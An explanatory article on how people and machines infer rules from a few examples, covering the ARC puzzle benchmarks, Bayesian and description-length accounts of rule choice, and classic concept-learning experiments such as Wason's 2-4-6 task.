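# How people and machines work out rules from a few examples: hypothesis testing, program search and what the puzzle benchmarks measure

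## What is a few-example rule puzzle?

A few-example rule puzzle gives a solver a few worked cases, usually two to five, in which a hidden rule has turned one thing into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. The best-studied puzzles of this kind are the coloured-grid problems of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Psychologists use these puzzles to study how people form and revise guesses, and AI researchers use them as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing systems.

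People and machines solve these puzzles in very different ways. People tend to guess a simple rule, check it against the worked cases and change it when a case contradicts it. Some computer systems generate large numbers of short programs and keep the ones that reproduce every worked case. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can write a candidate rule as code and fix it after an error. Other networks fill in the answer without stating a rule.

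### The grid format

An ARC grid is a rectangle of cells, each holding one of ten colours. The smallest grid is a single cell and the largest measures 30 by 30; Chollet gives a median height of 9 and a median width of 10. Each worked case, or demonstration, pairs an input grid with the output grid that the hidden rule gives for it. A typical puzzle has three demonstrations, followed by a test input shown without its output. A few puzzles have more than one test input. The grids in a puzzle can differ in size and colours, and an output may be larger or smaller than its input.

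The table below shows a very small puzzle from the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run competitions on the corpus. Digits stand for colours, as in the data files, and a slash separates the upper and lower rows of each 2-by-2 grid.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
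| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test input | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The answer is a grid of four 8s, because the rule fills the whole grid with the colour of the one cell that is not 0. No demonstration contains the colour 8 or has its coloured cell in the lower right corner, so memorising the three pairs does not give a solver the answer.

The solver builds the answer from scratch, choosing the grid's height and width and then a colour for every cell. Only an exact match earns credit, so a grid with one wrong cell scores the same as a blank one. If a puzzle has two test inputs, the solver must get both right. Random guessing almost never works, because a grid of 9 rows and 10 columns has 90 cells and, with ten possible colours, 10⁹⁰ possible fillings. On a multiple-choice question with eight options, a random guess is right one time in eight.

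Sébastien Ferré's *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) defines the format in symbols. A grid g is a matrix of colours, and an example is a pair e = (gⁱ, gᵒ) of an input grid and an output grid. A task, the field's usual word for a puzzle, is a pair T = (E, F), where E contains the demonstrations and F the test examples. A candidate rule is then a function f from grids to grids. It reproduces a demonstration when f(gⁱ) = gᵒ, and it solves the puzzle when this equation holds for every example in F. The solver is scored only on its output grids and does not have to state f.

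### One puzzle, step by step

ARC puzzle b230c067 has three demonstrations. In each one, the output recolours one of the input's shapes red and the rest blue. The designer's intended rule is to recolour the least common shape red and all the others blue. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) use this puzzle in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* to show how a reasonable guess can be wrong.

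Suppose a solver notices that the red shape in the first demonstration's output is the one farthest to the right. This suggests a hypothesis, a candidate rule not yet confirmed or rejected, that the rightmost shape becomes red and all the others become blue. To check it, the solver applies the rule to each demonstration's input and compares the result with the real output. The two match on the first demonstration, as expected, because the hypothesis came from it. They also match on the second, but not on the third, where the rightmost shape in the real output is blue and a different shape is red.

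The third demonstration is a counterexample, an example for which a hypothesis gives the wrong output. One counterexample is enough to reject a hypothesis, even one that matched the two earlier demonstrations, because the hidden rule has to produce the right output every time.

Most of the hypothesis still holds, because in all three demonstrations the shapes stay where they are, one turns red and the others turn blue. Only the way of picking the red shape has failed. The solver can refine the hypothesis, which means changing it in response to the error instead of starting again. Here, the solver needs to replace "rightmost" with a property shared by the shapes that turn red in all three demonstrations. Those shapes don't share a position, but each is the least common shape in its input. The refined hypothesis reproduces all three outputs, and the solver can apply it to the test input.

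A solver who never checks the third demonstration has no sign that "rightmost" is the wrong rule, because it picks out a shape in the test input, as "least common" does, and yields a complete, plausible grid. That grid was the most common wrong answer people gave to this puzzle. LeGris and colleagues call a rule that reproduces at least one demonstration but not all of them a partial match. They infer the rule from the finished grid, so they can't be sure which one a person had in mind. It may have been "rightmost" or "top right", which also fits the first two demonstrations.

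A partial-match rule does not fully reproduce the demonstrations, so a solver can detect the error by checking carefully. An alternative rule reproduces every demonstration but gives a different answer from the intended rule on the test input. The solver cannot detect this error because it has no more examples to check against.

### Core knowledge

To consider "the rightmost shape" or "the least common shape", a solver must already be able to divide a grid into shapes, compare them and count them. Chollet deliberately built the puzzles on abilities like these. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a solver picks up a new skill, and he wanted to measure that efficiency. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or practice. But learning from data always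 requires some assumptions about the data, so a fair comparison between a person and a machine needs a short, explicit list of assumptions that both can bring to the test.

Chollet took his list from the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke did much to establish. According to the theory, people have a few basic notions from infancy and share most of them with other primates. They expect objects to hold together, to go on existing when hidden, and to affect one another by touching. In a grid puzzle, a solver uses this notion to treat a patch of adjoining cells as a single object and to recognise it through scattered noise. People also expect some objects to pursue goals. ARC grids don't show time passing, but a solver may still read an input and its output as the start and end of a purposeful act, such as a line turning at obstacles on its way to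 a target. Chollet considers this notion helpful but perhaps not strictly necessary. The puzzles also draw on a sense of small numbers, used to count, sort or compare quantities up to about ten, and on elementary geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, copying, and the difference between inside and outside.

The puzzles don't use words, learned symbols such as arrows, or concepts such as "cat". To solve b230c067, a solver needs to understand objects, sameness of shape and a little counting. The solver must be able to tell red from blue but doesn't need to know anything else about them. Chollet also had most of the puzzles made by hand, each one unique. If a single program had generated them, a developer could have worked out that program and solved them all at once.

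Chollet admits that the list is less certain than it looks. Psychologists have not settled which notions people are born with, and he leaves open whether the puzzles capture them correctly. The technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) relies on a weaker claim, that children typically acquire these notions before the age of four and that all humans share them. That is enough for comparing adults with machines, because the comparison only requires every human test-taker to have the notions. The larger difficulty is that a machine may have more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Chollet wrote that such systems should not take the test, and a language model trained on much of the internet is plainly one of them.

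### The versions of ARC and their relatives

The original 2019 collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence". ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, explain that many of the older puzzles used only one transformation, such as "objects fall down", and that some could be solved by programs that tried enormous numbers of combinations. The new puzzles have larger grids with more objects, and they combine rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or how a rule applies depends on the context.

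ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops demonstrations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid with sixteen colours. Players aren't told the goal or how the game works, so they have to find out by acting. Their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. Like the grid puzzles, the games keep to core knowledge. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the move as the first major change of format since 2019. It answers a complaint Chollet made about his own test that year, that real problem-solving is often interactive, while an ARC solver gets a fixed handful of examples and cannot ask for another. Some published figures for ARC-AGI-3, including those in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), come from a July 2025 preview of six games and not from the full set.

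ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, keeps the original grid format but groups its puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Researchers can then check whether a solver who gets one puzzle about a concept right can also solve others about the same concept.

Puzzles of this general kind are much older than ARC. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, the test-taker sees an array of figures with one missing and picks from a set of options the figure that completes the pattern. In Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s, the solver sees six pictures that share a property beside six that lack it, and has to name the property. In the tabletop game Zendo, one player invents a secret rule about arrangements of small pieces.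 The other players build arrangements, learn whether each one obeys the rule, and try to state the rule.

### Attempts and test sets

A percentage score on these puzzles is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the solver was allowed. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, and after each one the solver learned only whether the grid was right or wrong. He allowed more than one because a puzzle may be slightly ambiguous and a solver may slip while filling in the cells. When LeGris and colleagues studied people's wrong answers, they set aside larger grids with only one or two wrong cells, since a misplaced click could explain them. ARC-AGI-2 allows both people and machines two attempts, according to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. Technical reports write "pass@2" for a puzzle that a solver gets right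 within two attempts. Other comparisons count a single attempt.

Extra attempts also let a solver earn credit without settling on one rule. With two attempts, a solver who cannot choose between "rightmost" and "least common" in b230c067 can submit a grid for each and earn full credit if either is correct. With one attempt, the same solver has to go back to the third demonstration or guess.

Which puzzles the solver faced matters just as much. Anyone can download the public sets with their answers, so a developer can study them and write the solutions into a program, and a language model may have been trained on them. ARC Prize therefore keeps other puzzles hidden. It uses the semi-private sets to test commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, so the puzzles have to be sent outside the foundation and could leak. It uses the private sets for the final scoring of competitions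 and guards them more tightly. For example, it gives the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to only a very small number of partners. The table gives the number of puzzles, or of games for ARC-AGI-3, in each set.

| Version | Public, for training or demonstration | Public, for evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
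| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | none | 55 | 55 |

The puzzle sets within one version can also differ in difficulty. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 have generally been easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, they sorted the puzzles into three evaluation sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately easier than the hidden ones, and the foundation refuses to publish official scores on the public games.

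Even specialists have confused the public and private sets. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a June 2024 announcement that compared a new method's score on public evaluation puzzles with another team's record on the private ones. The new method was ineligible for the private test because it needed internet access and more than the permitted twelve hours of computing.

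Hidden puzzles also become a less reliable test as they are reused. All four major ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them in that time. From each score, a team could learn a little about whether its latest change had helped on those puzzles, and it could adjust its system to them without ever seeing one.

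## How can three examples single out one rule?

Logic alone cannot single out a rule from three examples. In the small puzzle where a 2-by-2 grid fills with the colour of its one coloured cell, the demonstrations use the colours 1, 4 and 6. They therefore also fit the rule "fill the grid with that colour, unless the colour is 8, in which case change nothing". The test input contains an 8, so the two rules give different answers. Anyone can write a rule that fits the three demonstrations and gives whatever answer they like for the test input. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

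There are 10,000 ways to colour a 2-by-2 grid with ten colours. A rule for turning these grids into 2-by-2 grids assigns one of 10,000 outputs to each of the 10,000 inputs, so there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. Three demonstrations fix three of those assignments and leave 10³⁹⁹⁸⁸ rules. For the test input, exactly one in 10,000 of the remaining rules gives four 8s, the same share as for every other grid. The demonstrations have eliminated almost every rule without making any answer more common among the rest. If grids can be any size, infinitely many rules fit the demonstrations.

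In the number game experiment, people see a few numbers from a hidden set and judge which other numbers belong to it. As *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) points out, the single example 16 fits "square numbers", "powers of two", "evens", "97 and 16" and infinitely many other concepts. People still have definite opinions. After seeing 16, they rate 64 as about 50% likely to belong. They must already prefer some rules to others, because the example doesn't contain a preference.

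### What a counterexample can and cannot do

One response is to look for refutation instead of proof. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A universal statement covers cases that nobody has seen, so no list of observed cases implies it, but a single counterexample contradicts it. A rule for a grid puzzle is a universal statement about grids, so the third demonstration in b230c067 could refute the "rightmost" rule even though the first two fit it.

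Popper called a theory that survives its tests "corroborated", and only for the time being. He denied that survival shows a theory to be true or even probable. He argued that any principle allowing the step from observed cases to a general law would itself be a general statement that needed support from a further principle, and so on without end. He thought that claiming the law was only probable led to the same regress.

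Refutation works unusually well in grid puzzles because the demonstrations contain no measurement error, but it still leaves the solver with far too many rules. A solver who favors "rightmost" can add an exception for the third demonstration, and the patched rule then fits all three. Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory this way, and he proposed that scientists adopt a method that forbids it. But a puzzle solver has to submit a grid, and so needs a reason to prefer "least common" to the patched "rightmost". Refutation can't provide one, since no demonstration refutes either rule.

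### Bayes' rule for deterministic rules

The Bayesian approach takes the step that Popper rejected. It gives every rule h a prior, P(h), which is how plausible the solver takes the rule to be before seeing the examples. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the rule's probability once the solver has seen the demonstrations E:

P(h | E) = P(E | h) P(h) / Σ P(E | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over all the rules under consideration. P(E | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the demonstrations if h is the hidden rule. For a rule that always gives the same output for the same input, this is very simple, at least while the solver takes the inputs as given. The likelihood is 1 if the rule reproduces every demonstration and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. For two surviving rules the likelihoods and the sum cancel:

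P(h₁ | E) / P(h₂ | E) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

A demonstration either eliminates a rule or leaves it possible. When some rules are eliminated, the remaining ones all become more probable, because the eliminated rules' probability is divided among them. Their odds relative to one another stay the same.

The choice between rules now depends on the prior. Ray Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based a sequence's prior on the length of the programs that make a universal computer, one able to run any program, print that sequence. The same idea can be applied to rules by writing each one as a string of 0s and 1s in a fixed language and giving a rule of L bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. That is the chance of producing the string by tossing a fair coin L times, so each extra bit halves the prior. L is the rule's description length if no shorter string states the same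 rule. Solomonoff's full version adds up the contributions of all the programs that produce a sequence, so having many short programs also raises a sequence's prior.

In b230c067, suppose that "rightmost" takes 8 bits to state, "least common" takes 12, and "rightmost" with an exception for the third demonstration takes 14. All three lengths are invented. For the table, these three rules are the only candidates.

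| Rule | Length | Probability after two demonstrations | Probability after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rightmost" | 8 bits | 92.8% | 0% |
| "Least common" | 12 bits | 5.8% | 80% |
| "Rightmost" with an exception | 14 bits | 1.4% | 20% |

The odds of "rightmost" against "least common" start at 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻¹², or 16 to 1. They stay there after two demonstrations, because both rules reproduce both. After the third, which "rightmost" fails to reproduce, they are zero to one. The patched rule fits all three, but its exception makes it 2 bits longer than "least common", so it trails by 4 to 1. Popper dealt with patches by convention. Here a patch lowers a rule's probability, and a longer patch lowers it more. If two rules that fit all the demonstrations have the same length, as can happen in a real puzzle, they remain tied.

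Information theorist Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length method gives the same ranking using data compression. A sender has to convey the demonstrations' outputs to someone who already has the inputs. The sender states a rule and then corrects any outputs the rule gets wrong, and the best rule makes the whole message shortest. "Least common" needs 12 bits and no corrections. "Rightmost" needs 8 bits plus a correction to the third output, and if the correction takes 6 bits, the total is again 14.

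### Why short rules come first

If shorter rules are more probable, a solver can try rules from shortest to longest and stop at the first one that reproduces every demonstration, because no other rule that fits will be more probable. Similarly, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) shows that, for programs that print a given string, the probability under Solomonoff's prior that the true program is at least k bits longer than the shortest one is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

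Even a solver who doesn't believe in the prior has a reason to prefer short rules, because there are few of them and considering more rules turns up more that fit by luck. At most 256 rules can be stated in 8 bits, and at most 4,096 in 12 bits. Suppose each input in b230c067 contained four shapes, and a wrong rule had a one-in-four chance of picking the red one each time. Of 256 wrong rules, about 16 would fit two demonstrations and 4 would fit three. Of 4,096, about 256 would fit two and 64 would fit three. A fit is therefore better evidence when the rule comes from a short list, provided the solver fixed the list before seeing the demonstrations. The early success of "rightmost" is also unremarkable, since two demonstrations with only a few shapes each aren't enough to eliminate lucky rules.

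When a counterexample eliminates the leading rule, the remaining rules share its probability. In an exact Bayesian calculation, "least common" was on the list from the start with a small probability, so the calculation does not have to invent or refine a rule. No person or computer can keep such a list in full. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* tested a system that drew its guesses from the prior alone, without looking at the example numbers. Its judgments matched people's poorly because there were too many possible concepts for blind guessing to reach the good ones. In practice, a solver has to use the examples to generate rules, and a failed rule that was mostly right is a good starting point for the next one.

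### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how much trouble this causes. He defined "grue" to cover green things that people have already observed and blue things that nobody has observed yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

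"Green" is simpler than "grue" only for someone who starts with "green" and "blue" and needs a clause about observation to define "grue". A speaker who starts with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if already observed, green if not) has to define "green" as "grue if already observed, bleen if not", which makes "green" the more complicated term.

Grid puzzles have the same problem. A domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of problem, might have a built-in operation that fills a grid with a colour. It could instead have one that fills the grid unless the colour is 8. In that DSL the odd rule is short and the ordinary one needs a special case for 8. A less contrived DSL might have a command for finding the rarest shape but require users to work out "rightmost" from coordinates. If that swapped the lengths of the two rules for b230c067, the odds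 after two demonstrations would be 16 to 1 in favour of "least common". Users of the two languages would agree on which of these two rules to prefer only after the third demonstration.

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The proof is short. Someone can write an interpreter in A that runs programs from B, so any B program becomes an A program at the fixed cost of adding the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. In terms of priors, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, changing the language multiplies them by no more than a constant factor.

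A constant is harmless if there is enough data. Suppose a solver sees a long series of inputs, learning the right output after each prediction, and always predicts the output with the most prior probability among the surviving rules. When the prediction is wrong, the rules that gave the right answer held at most half of the surviving probability, and the others are eliminated, so the total at least halves with each mistake. A true rule of 12 bits always contributes 2⁻¹² to that total, so the solver can make at most 12 mistakes. A change of language that adds c bits to the true rule allows at most c more mistakes, which hardly matters over a million cases.

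An ARC solver gets about three demonstrations and a test. A guarantee of no more than 12 mistakes is worthless with so few examples, and the constant c weakens it further. Even if c were only 10 bits, under the theorem each rule's length could change by up to 10 bits in either direction. The 4-bit advantage of "rightmost" could then become a 16-bit disadvantage, or odds of 65,536 to 1 against it. An interpreter for a practical programming language is far longer than 10 bits.

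Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different versions of Solomonoff's prior almost surely come to agree as the data grow without limit, but that this gives no reason to expect a green emerald after any finite number of green ones. Nor can anyone use the prior directly, because no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for every string. A real solver needs a computable approximation, and approximations may not agree even in the long run. Neth supports this with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting 0s and 1s, a computer can generate a sequence in which each digit is the one the method rated less likely, so the method never learns to predict it. Another method may learn that sequence easily and fail on a different one, so two approximations can go on disagreeing forever.

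A natural choice of language would help. Researchers have suggested choosing one whose interpreter is short when written in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that this only moves the choice to the reference language.

The question has a better answer for puzzles than for emeralds because a person designed the puzzles. The solver needs a language close to the designer's, not one in which nature is simple. Chollet's list of core knowledge partly describes that language, in which rules about objects, small numbers and basic geometry are short, while a special case for colour 8 takes longer to state. Favouring short rules makes sense in ARC because the designer and the solver find roughly the same things simple. People share this sense of simplicity, but a machine has to get it from its developer or from data that people made.

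### When the designer is trying to help

The designer also chose the example inputs, which we have so far treated as given, so a solver can ask why the designer drew these grids and not others. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares three assumptions about where examples come from, each with its own likelihood.

Under weak sampling, someone picks an item at random from everything available and then labels it correctly. The choice of item doesn't depend on the rule, so the example only eliminates rules that conflict with its label. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random from the items that fit the rule. If a rule covers |h| items, each has a probability of 1/|h|, and n independent examples have a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. Among the rules that fit all the examples, narrower ones therefore give those examples a higher probability,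 which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum named the size principle.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the number game to illustrate how a few examples can single out a rule. The examples 2 and 8 are both even, and both are powers of two. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 upwards. If repeats are allowed, the chance of drawing 2 and then 8 at random is 1 in 2,500 from the even numbers and 1 in 36 from the powers of two. This favours "powers of two" by about 69 to 1 before accounting for priors. People may favour it less strongly. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes software that searched for better models of 272,700 human responses in the number game. One model it produced treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian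 would.

Similar reasoning applies to b230c067, where every input contains a shape that is rarer than the rest. A designer with "least common" in mind has to arrange this each time, but one with "rightmost" in mind doesn't. Suppose the second designer would do so by accident in one grid out of four. Each demonstration then favours "least common" by 4 to 1, and two favour it by 16 to 1. This exactly cancels the head start of "rightmost" before the third demonstration.

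Teaching-based sampling goes further and assumes that the designer picks examples in order to be understood. In the model that Shafto and colleagues propose, the teacher favours examples d that would lead a learner to the right rule, and the learner allows for this:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)ᵅ

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among examples that fit. Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers start from random sampling and apply the two equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

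Suppose a designer can show one of two grids. In the first, the rightmost shape is also the rarest, so a learner who began with even odds on the two rules still gives the right one a probability of 1/2. In the second, the rightmost and rarest shapes are different, and the learner becomes certain. With α = 1 the designer picks the second grid twice as often as the first, and with α = 10 about a thousand times as often. A helpful designer who noticed that "rightmost" was tempting would include the third demonstration in b230c067, but one who never thought of "rightmost" would have no reason to.

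Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about a hidden rectangle. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, marking points inside or outside a rectangle to help someone else guess it. On trials with two points, and after adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge. Random choice would have spread the points evenly. When students had to guess a rectangle from two inside points, those who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw one with the points near its corners. Students who had no teacher showed no significant preference for corners. The two groups also differed in that students without a teacher picked their own points, but the results fit the idea that people read an example differently when they think someone chose it for them.

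The demonstrations are evidence about the designer as well as the rule. The even odds in b230c067 came from a guess that someone thinking of "rightmost" would include a rarest shape one time in four. If that designer always added an odd shape as a decoy, its presence would not favor either rule, and the odds would go back to 16 to 1. A solver who knows a designer's habits can learn more from three demonstrations than one who knows only the grids. But relying on those habits could mislead the solver if a program had picked the inputs at random.

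### The order of the examples

Exact Bayesian inference gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, as long as the likelihood doesn't depend on the order. With deterministic rules, a hypothesis that fails the third demonstration would fail it in any position, so all six orders of three demonstrations lead to the same probabilities. The order might matter to a solver who builds a guess from the first demonstration and repairs it later. In the third demonstration of b230c067, the red shape is not the rightmost one, so a solver who saw that demonstration first might never think of "rightmost".

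Researchers can test this by showing different groups the same demonstrations in different orders and comparing their answers, including their errors. A difference would count against exact Bayesian inference only if people had no reason to think the order meant something. Teachers often do put their examples in a meaningful order. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught patterns in text by giving strings that did or did not match, and found that their helpful examples came in clusters, so shuffling them would lose information. A fair test would therefore shuffle the demonstrations at random and tell participants so.

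## How do people test guesses about a rule?

People have only a few guesses in mind at once. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how they test and change those guesses. In most of the classic experiments, people could choose which examples to ask about, which they can't do in ARC.

### Focusing and scanning

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin described experiments on what they called concept attainment. In one, they laid out 81 cards showing every combination of shape (cross, square or circle), colour (green, red or black), number of figures (one to three) and number of borders (one to three). The experimenter chose a concept, such as "red circles", and pointed to one card that fitted it. The participant then picked other cards one at a time, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted.

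A concept of this kind fixes each of four attributes at one of three values or leaves it free, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations, or 255 concepts without the one that fixes nothing. If the first card shows three red circles with two borders, only 15 concepts remain, because the concept can use only features that this card has.

In conservative focusing, the participant keeps the first card as a reference and changes one feature at a time. The table shows how this works for "red circles".

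| Card chosen | Fits? | Conclusion | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red circles, two borders | Yes | Number doesn't matter | 7 |
| Three green circles, two borders | No | Must be red | 4 |
| Three red crosses, two borders | No | Must be circles | 2 |
| Three red circles, one border | Yes | Borders don't matter | 1 |

The participant finds the concept in four tests without listing the candidates. A riskier version, focus gambling, changes several features at once. If the participant changes the number and the borders together and the card still fits, only three of the 15 concepts remain. If the card doesn't fit, 12 remain, and the participant doesn't know which change was responsible.

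In scanning, people start from whole hypotheses instead of single features. McGlynn (1967), in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, distinguishes simultaneous scanning, in which a participant tests many hypotheses at once, from successive scanning, in which they test one at a time. A successive scanner who suspects "green squares" picks cards with green squares, keeps the hypothesis as long as the cards fit it, and tries another hypothesis when a card doesn't fit. A simultaneous scanner can eliminate more hypotheses with each card but has to remember which ones are still possible.

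In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) pointed out a weakness in successive scanning. Suppose the concept is "red figures", which covers 27 cards, and the participant believes it is "red circles", which covers nine. All nine are red figures, so the participant can check every one without finding the mistake. Wason thought this might not happen often with Bruner's cards, because the red squares and crosses on the table would remind people of other possibilities.

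Accounts differ somewhat on which strategy people prefer. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Chapter Summary & Learning Outcomes*, from a psychology textbook, describes conservative focusing as the usual choice when participants select the cards. Klayman and Ha (1987) review similar tasks in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* and conclude that people mostly test one hypothesis at a time, because planning an efficient series of tests and remembering the results takes effort. Bruner and his colleagues also thought that memory mattered, and that people turned to focusing partly because scanning required so much of it. But when McGlynn had pairs solve such problems, allowing only some of them to use pencil and paper made no difference.

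Whether focusing works also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the concept is "red or a circle" and a participant starts from three red circles. Changing only the colour still gets a yes, because the figures are circles, and changing only the shape gets a yes because the figures are red. The participant would wrongly conclude that neither colour nor shape matters. McGlynn's pairs used focusing less for "or" concepts than for "and" concepts, which were the easiest of the five kinds he tested.

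### The 2-4-6 task

Wason designed a task in which the mistake with "red circles" would be hard to avoid. He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers are related. Working alone, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, called triples, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. They kept a written record so they didn't have to rely on memory. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they could continue, up to a total of 45 minutes.

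The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students began with a narrower guess, such as "numbers that go up in twos". Every triple that fitted this guess, such as 8, 10, 12, also fitted the rule, so testing such triples could never show that the guess was wrong. Testing 6, 4, 2 couldn't either, because it breaks both the rule and the guess. To refute the guess, a student had to test a triple that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2, 4, 7.

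Six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one announced nothing. Of the 22 who were wrong, ten got it right on their second attempt, three made no further announcement, and nine announced at least one more wrong rule. The table shows the attempts of a 19-year-old first-year student who needed five announcements and 17 minutes to find the rule.

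| Triples tested | Rule announced, in brief | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | Add two each time | No |
| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | The middle number is the average of the others | No |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | No |
| 12 8 4 (didn't fit) | Add the same number each time | No |
| 1 4 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Yes |

All the triples in the first four rows have equal steps. The three middle announcements state nearly the same rule in different words, and Wason found other students who reworded a rejected rule this way. He suspected they believed they had changed the rule when they had changed only its description. He compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording.

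A 21-year-old who got the rule right first time worked differently. She began with 3, 6, 9, noting that three goes into the second number twice and the third three times. She then tried 2, 4, 8, followed by 2, 4, 10 and 2, 5, 10, each of which broke a pattern the previous triples had shared. After learning that 10, 6, 4 didn't fit, she concentrated on order. Much like a focuser with Bruner's cards, she was finding out which properties a triple could lose and still fit the rule.

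The six students who were right first time wrote an average of 8 triples before announcing a rule, against 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. On average, 21% of the triples written by the six didn't fit the rule, compared with 4% for the others. The six also tried many more triples that conflicted with a reason they had given. Wason concluded that most of the students relied on confirming evidence and that very few tested their beliefs spontaneously. He linked the willingness to do so to Popper's demand that scientists try to refute their theories.

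Wason considered that students used to number-series puzzles might have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. But this could not explain why nine of them made a second wrong announcement, since by then they knew that a rule could fit every triple so far and still be wrong. However, the successful students wrote twice as many triples as the others, so patience may have helped them as much as any wish to refute their guesses.

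### When a positive test can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha accept Wason's results but reject the idea that his students were avoiding refutation. They call a test positive if the person expects the example to fit the rule, and negative if the person expects it not to fit. Wason's students preferred positive tests. Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the examples that fit the guess overlap with those that fit the true rule. The table shows the possibilities for someone who guesses "up in twos".

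| How the guess relates to the truth | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess lies inside the true rule | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2 4 7 fits |
| The two partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1 3 5 doesn't fit | Yes: 4 6 2 fits |
| True rule lies inside the guess | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1 3 5 doesn't fit | No |
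| The two have nothing in common | Impossible here, since both cover 2 4 6 | Yes, every time | Sometimes |
| The two are identical | Up in twos | No | No |

Wason's task is shown in the first row. His advice would fail in the third row, because someone who tested only triples that break "up in twos" would hear "no" every time and never find the mistake. Trying an example that you expect to fail is therefore different from trying to prove yourself wrong. The two look the same in Wason's task because only an example that you expect to fail can refute a guess that is too narrow.

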